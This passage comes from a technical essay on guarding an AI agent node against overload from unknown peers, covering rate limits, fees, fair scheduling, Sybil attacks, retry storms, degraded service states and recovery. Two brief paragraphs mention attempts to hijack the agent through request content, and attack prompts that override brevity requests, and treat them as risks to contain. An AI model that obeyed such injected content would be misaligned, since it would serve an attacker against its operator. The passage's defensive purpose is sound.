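The node also reserves accelerator memory. According to *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), common serving systems admit a request if its next step fits in memory, without reserving memory for later growth. This node limits each stranger's context to 10,000 tokens, which take up 3.3 gigabytes. Twelve running tasks can therefore use 39 gigabytes, less than 30% of the 180 available for caches.

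Three tasks are ahead of the stranger's in the queue. At full load a place comes free about every 3.3 seconds, so the stranger's task gets the fourth one after around 13 seconds. The node starts a sandbox only at this point, to convert one report. With 12 tasks sharing 600 tokens a second, each gets 50, and the model writes its 1,100 tokens in 22 seconds. The node releases the other 900 reserved tokens, confirms the payment, sends the answer and deletes the sandbox.

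The outermost layer can reject traffic with the least work, but the operator learns least about what was rejected there, as Yanacek explains in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an account of practice at Amazon. A proxy that drops a connection can record only the network address, whereas a node that refuses a request at the fourth check can also record the domain and the kind of task. The operator needs both layers, with the outer layer's limit set high enough that it rejects traffic only in a large flood.

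### What each measure adds

If the strangers' share is S tokens a second and the cap on an answer is C tokens, unknown peers together can get

answers per minute = 60 × S / C

at full length. With S = 600 and C = 2,000, that is 18. Two identities that each send the permitted ten requests a minute ask for 20, so they can fill the share without breaking any rule. The table adds the measures one at a time.

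| Measure added | What fills the capacity open to strangers | What remains for others |
|---|---|---|
| None | About four prompts a minute that each draw 32,768 tokens | Almost nothing |
| Cap of 2,000 tokens | 60 prompts a minute from one peer | Almost nothing |
| Ten requests a minute per identity | Six identities | Almost nothing |
| 30% share for strangers | Two identities | 1,400 tokens a second for known peers |
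| Fair scheduling | Two identities | Also an equal share for each honest stranger |
| Fee of one cent | Two identities and $10.80 an hour | The same, and the operator earns the fees |

Reserving capacity for known peers makes the share left for strangers easier to fill, since an attacker now needs only two identities instead of six. But known peers keep 1,400 tokens a second, enough for 42 full-length answers a minute, however many strangers attack.

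With fair scheduling, one honest stranger among k busy attacking identities gets 1/(k + 1) of the share. That is 300 tokens a second against one attacking identity and 6 against 99, or one full-length answer every five and a half minutes. A queue with six waiting places can't hold all hundred peers, so when it is full, a newcomer's task replaces that of the waiting peer that has had the most service. An honest stranger may have to try several times before its turn comes.

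The fee adds up to $10.80 an hour, or $259 a day, because the share can serve 1,080 answers an hour.

When known peers aren't using all of their 1,400 tokens a second, the node could lend the rest to strangers. Yanacek says Amazon does something similar by giving lower priority to requests above a client's limit. But a full-length answer takes 40 seconds, so known peers might have to wait up to 40 seconds to get the capacity back unless the server can pause a stranger's answer.

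### Checking the speed and the price

The illustrative node's assumed speed of 500 tokens a second per accelerator is plausible for current hardware. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured a capacity of 2.78 calls a second on one H100 accelerator, using a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts of 12,000 tokens. At about 400 written tokens per call, that is about 1,100 tokens a second. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), output per accelerator falls from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200 as the speed for each user rises from 25 tokens a second to 260. The node's assumed speed is within that range, although the models and chips differ.

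Rent for the accelerators depends mostly on their age. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists median prices for November 2026 of $1.60 an hour per accelerator for the H100 generation and $5.45 for the newest. Four accelerators cost $6.40 or $21.80 an hour, and the strangers' 30% comes to $1.92 or $6.54. One-cent fees cover that part of the rent if strangers use at least 18% of their capacity on the older chips, or 61% on the newest.

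The same fee would be far too low for an operator who rents the model by the token. At the earlier example's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a task that uses its whole budget costs 9 cents. The operator would lose 8 cents on each such task, or $86 an hour when the share is full.

Any fee also needs regular review because inference costs can fall quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists costs of $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, depending on the hardware. At those rates, 2,000 tokens cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that some costs fell by more than half in one to two months.

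### Four attackers against this node

Each known peer may use up to a quarter of the reserved capacity, or 350 tokens a second. This follows a suggestion in Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* to let any one client occupy at most 25% of a server's threads.

| Attacker | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Anonymous peer | Read the agent card, hold connections and use up key fetches. With one domain, it can also buy ten answers a minute, over half the strangers' share, for $6 an hour |
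| Sybil attacker | Fill the strangers' share with two domains. With 99, it can cut an honest stranger to 6 tokens a second. It can't use the reserved 1,400 |
| Hostile member | Take 350 tokens a second from other known peers and misuse its permissions until the operator revokes them. Four such members could fill the reserved capacity |
| Compromised peer | Whatever its owner's account allows, mixed with the owner's honest requests, until a spending cap or the owner stops it |

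Any peer can also try to hijack the node through the content of a request. If a stranger succeeds, the agent can use only public sources and a sandbox without credentials, so the stranger gets at most 2,000 tokens of unwanted text for the cent it paid. A hostile member may do more harm, because members often have access to private data, so their permissions need to be set as carefully as their rate limits.

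### Trading strength for usefulness

A lower cap makes the strangers' share harder to fill but rules out longer work.

| Cap per task | Longest answer, roughly | Answers a minute | Identities that fill the share | Cost of filling it at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 375 words | 72 | 8 | $43.20 an hour |
| 1,000 tokens | 750 words | 36 | 4 | $21.60 an hour |
| 2,000 tokens | 1,500 words | 18 | 2 | $10.80 an hour |
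| 8,000 tokens | 6,000 words | 4.5 | 1 | $2.70 an hour |

The last column depends on the flat fee. If the node charges half a cent per thousand tokens instead, filling the share costs $10.80 an hour whatever the cap. An operator who wants to offer strangers long reports should therefore charge by the token. The node could also set the cap by skill, with 500 tokens for a quick lookup and 2,000 for a comparison.

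Changing the strangers' share moves capacity between them and known peers. If strangers get 60%, they can have 36 answers a minute, and an honest stranger among 99 attackers gets 12 tokens a second instead of 6. Known peers are left with 800 tokens a second. If they need 1,200 tokens a second in their busiest hour, the strangers' guaranteed share can't exceed 40%.

### Behaviour under overload

By retrying failed calls, honest peers can keep a node overloaded after an attack has ended. Zhang and Wang sent a server calls at 60% of its capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a call after two minutes and retried up to three times. Four attempts per call raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%, and none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst got an answer in time on any of the three models. Without retries, service returned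 within those 12 minutes on all three.

When the server stopped working on calls from clients that had left, it delivered 13% to 38% of the later calls. Normal service still didn't return, because most retries reached the model just before their own deadline.

Refusing requests early worked when the limit was low enough. On one model, a limit of 100 requests in the server restored service, although 477 calls failed in each run. A limit of 338, the number the server could finish within the clients' two-minute deadline, restored service in only two of four runs. The illustrative node admits 18 requests, a third of the 54 full-length answers it could finish within its three-minute deadline, which is similar to the ratio of 100 to 338.

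The node can also attach a retry to the task already in progress. In the experiment, this delivered every call from the burst onwards, some of them late. A2A messages have an identifier that makes this possible if peers repeat it when they retry. The node must also match the peer's identity, or one peer could attach itself to another's task. Attaching retries doesn't stop a hostile peer, which can use new identifiers.

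Besides refusing requests, the node can reduce the work it does for each one. Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe how Microsoft's Bing search engine moves between a small set of reduced services that engineers have tested in advance. Bing handles about two traffic surges a week this way. The node could have four such states:

| State | When it starts | Service for unknown peers |
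|---|---|---|
| Normal | By default | Answers of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Short answers | Text slows by a fifth for a minute | Answers of up to 1,600 tokens |
| Lookups only | The strangers' queue stays full for a minute | Answers of up to 500 tokens |
| Closed | Known peers start to miss their deadlines | No new tasks |

Shorter answers raise the maximum for strangers from 18 a minute to 22.5. In *BeLLMan*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked a model for summaries 5% to 20% shorter when their server was busy. This cut delays by up to a factor of eight and let the server complete 19% more requests during congestion, with little loss of quality. The method suits summaries better than computer code. An attack prompt may override a request to be brief, so the node has to enforce the lower length limit in code.

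Restricting strangers to lookups refuses the most demanding work first. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) tested a similar policy, which never refused short requests. Another policy refused nothing and postponed all kinds of longer work equally, but tasks piled up and far fewer finished usefully.

Switching to a weaker model is riskier because retries can use more capacity than the faster model saves. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example in which the strong model takes 100 milliseconds and the weak one takes 60. If the weak model fails 60% of the time and callers retry after 80% of failures, each task takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 1.92 attempts, or 115 milliseconds, so the weak model uses 15% more capacity than the strong one. These numbers are hypothetical, but agents can retry automatically, so the operator should measure how often they do before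 relying on a weaker model.

The node should close to strangers only as a last resort, because closing denies them service just as a successful attack would. A full strangers' queue isn't reason enough if known peers still get good service. If an accelerator fails, however, the 600 tokens a second may be needed elsewhere. Google's *Handling Overload* similarly describes servers refusing less important requests sooner. Even when closed to strangers, the node should keep answering polls and let strangers finish tasks they have started, since abandoning those tasks wastes the work already done.

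### Signals to watch

Response time alone can hide an overload. Yanacek points out that if a service rejects 60% of its traffic, its median response time may look excellent, because rejections are fast. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) likewise notes that refusing excess work immediately keeps latency from rising with load. The operator should therefore measure accepted and refused requests separately, and also watch:

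- The time between tokens. Reddy and colleagues found that it rose earlier than waiting time as load increased, so it gives some warning.
- Refusals by peer and by check. Many refusals at the queue from known domains suggest a retry loop, while failed signatures from one address block suggest an attack on the identity check.
- New domains, half-open tasks and cancellations. A sudden rise in domains that each send just under ten requests a minute is a likely sign of a Sybil attack.
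- Work that nobody receives. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the server's standard counter missed between a fifth and two thirds of the prompt tokens that it had admitted, because it ignored requests that ended before their first word. Comparing it with the server's count of admitted tokens reveals the gap.
- Recorded spending. The operator should run a task with a known cost and check that the budget falls by that amount.

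The spending test matters because gateways measure A2A usage differently. API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets* warns that its gateway reports zero cost for A2A calls, so they never use up a budget. MuleSoft's *A2A Token Based Rate Limit Policy* counts tokens in A2A traffic, but it uses GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer, so the counts are only estimates for other models.

An operator who adds servers automatically under load should base that decision on demand from known peers. Otherwise, a flood of requests from unknown peers can make the operator rent more hardware.

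### Recovery

After an overload, reopening the node fully can bring it down again. Peers may all return at once, and a restarted node has lost its cached keys and instructions, so each request takes more work than usual. The operator can reopen in stages:

1. Refuse new tasks from strangers at the proxy, with return times spread at random over several minutes.
2. Remove the cause, for example by revoking a stolen credential, blocking a domain or fixing a retry loop.
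3. Discard waiting tasks whose deadlines have passed, and refund their fees.
4. Give strangers 60 tokens a second, and double that every five minutes while known peers' answers stay fast. The share is back to 600 after 20 minutes.

If the whole service keeps crashing, Google suggests admitting as little as 1% of traffic until most servers are healthy. Cutting traffic to just below the level that caused the crashes is rarely enough, because only some of the servers are working by then.

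The operator should rehearse all of this on a test copy of the node. Two test identities can fill the strangers' share while a third acts as an honest stranger and a fourth as a known peer. The known peer should still get fast answers, and the honest stranger should get about a third of the share. Yanacek recommends raising the load far beyond the point where a service reaches its limit. The number of useful answers should level off. If it drops sharply, the node is still doing too much work on requests that it will refuse or never finish.
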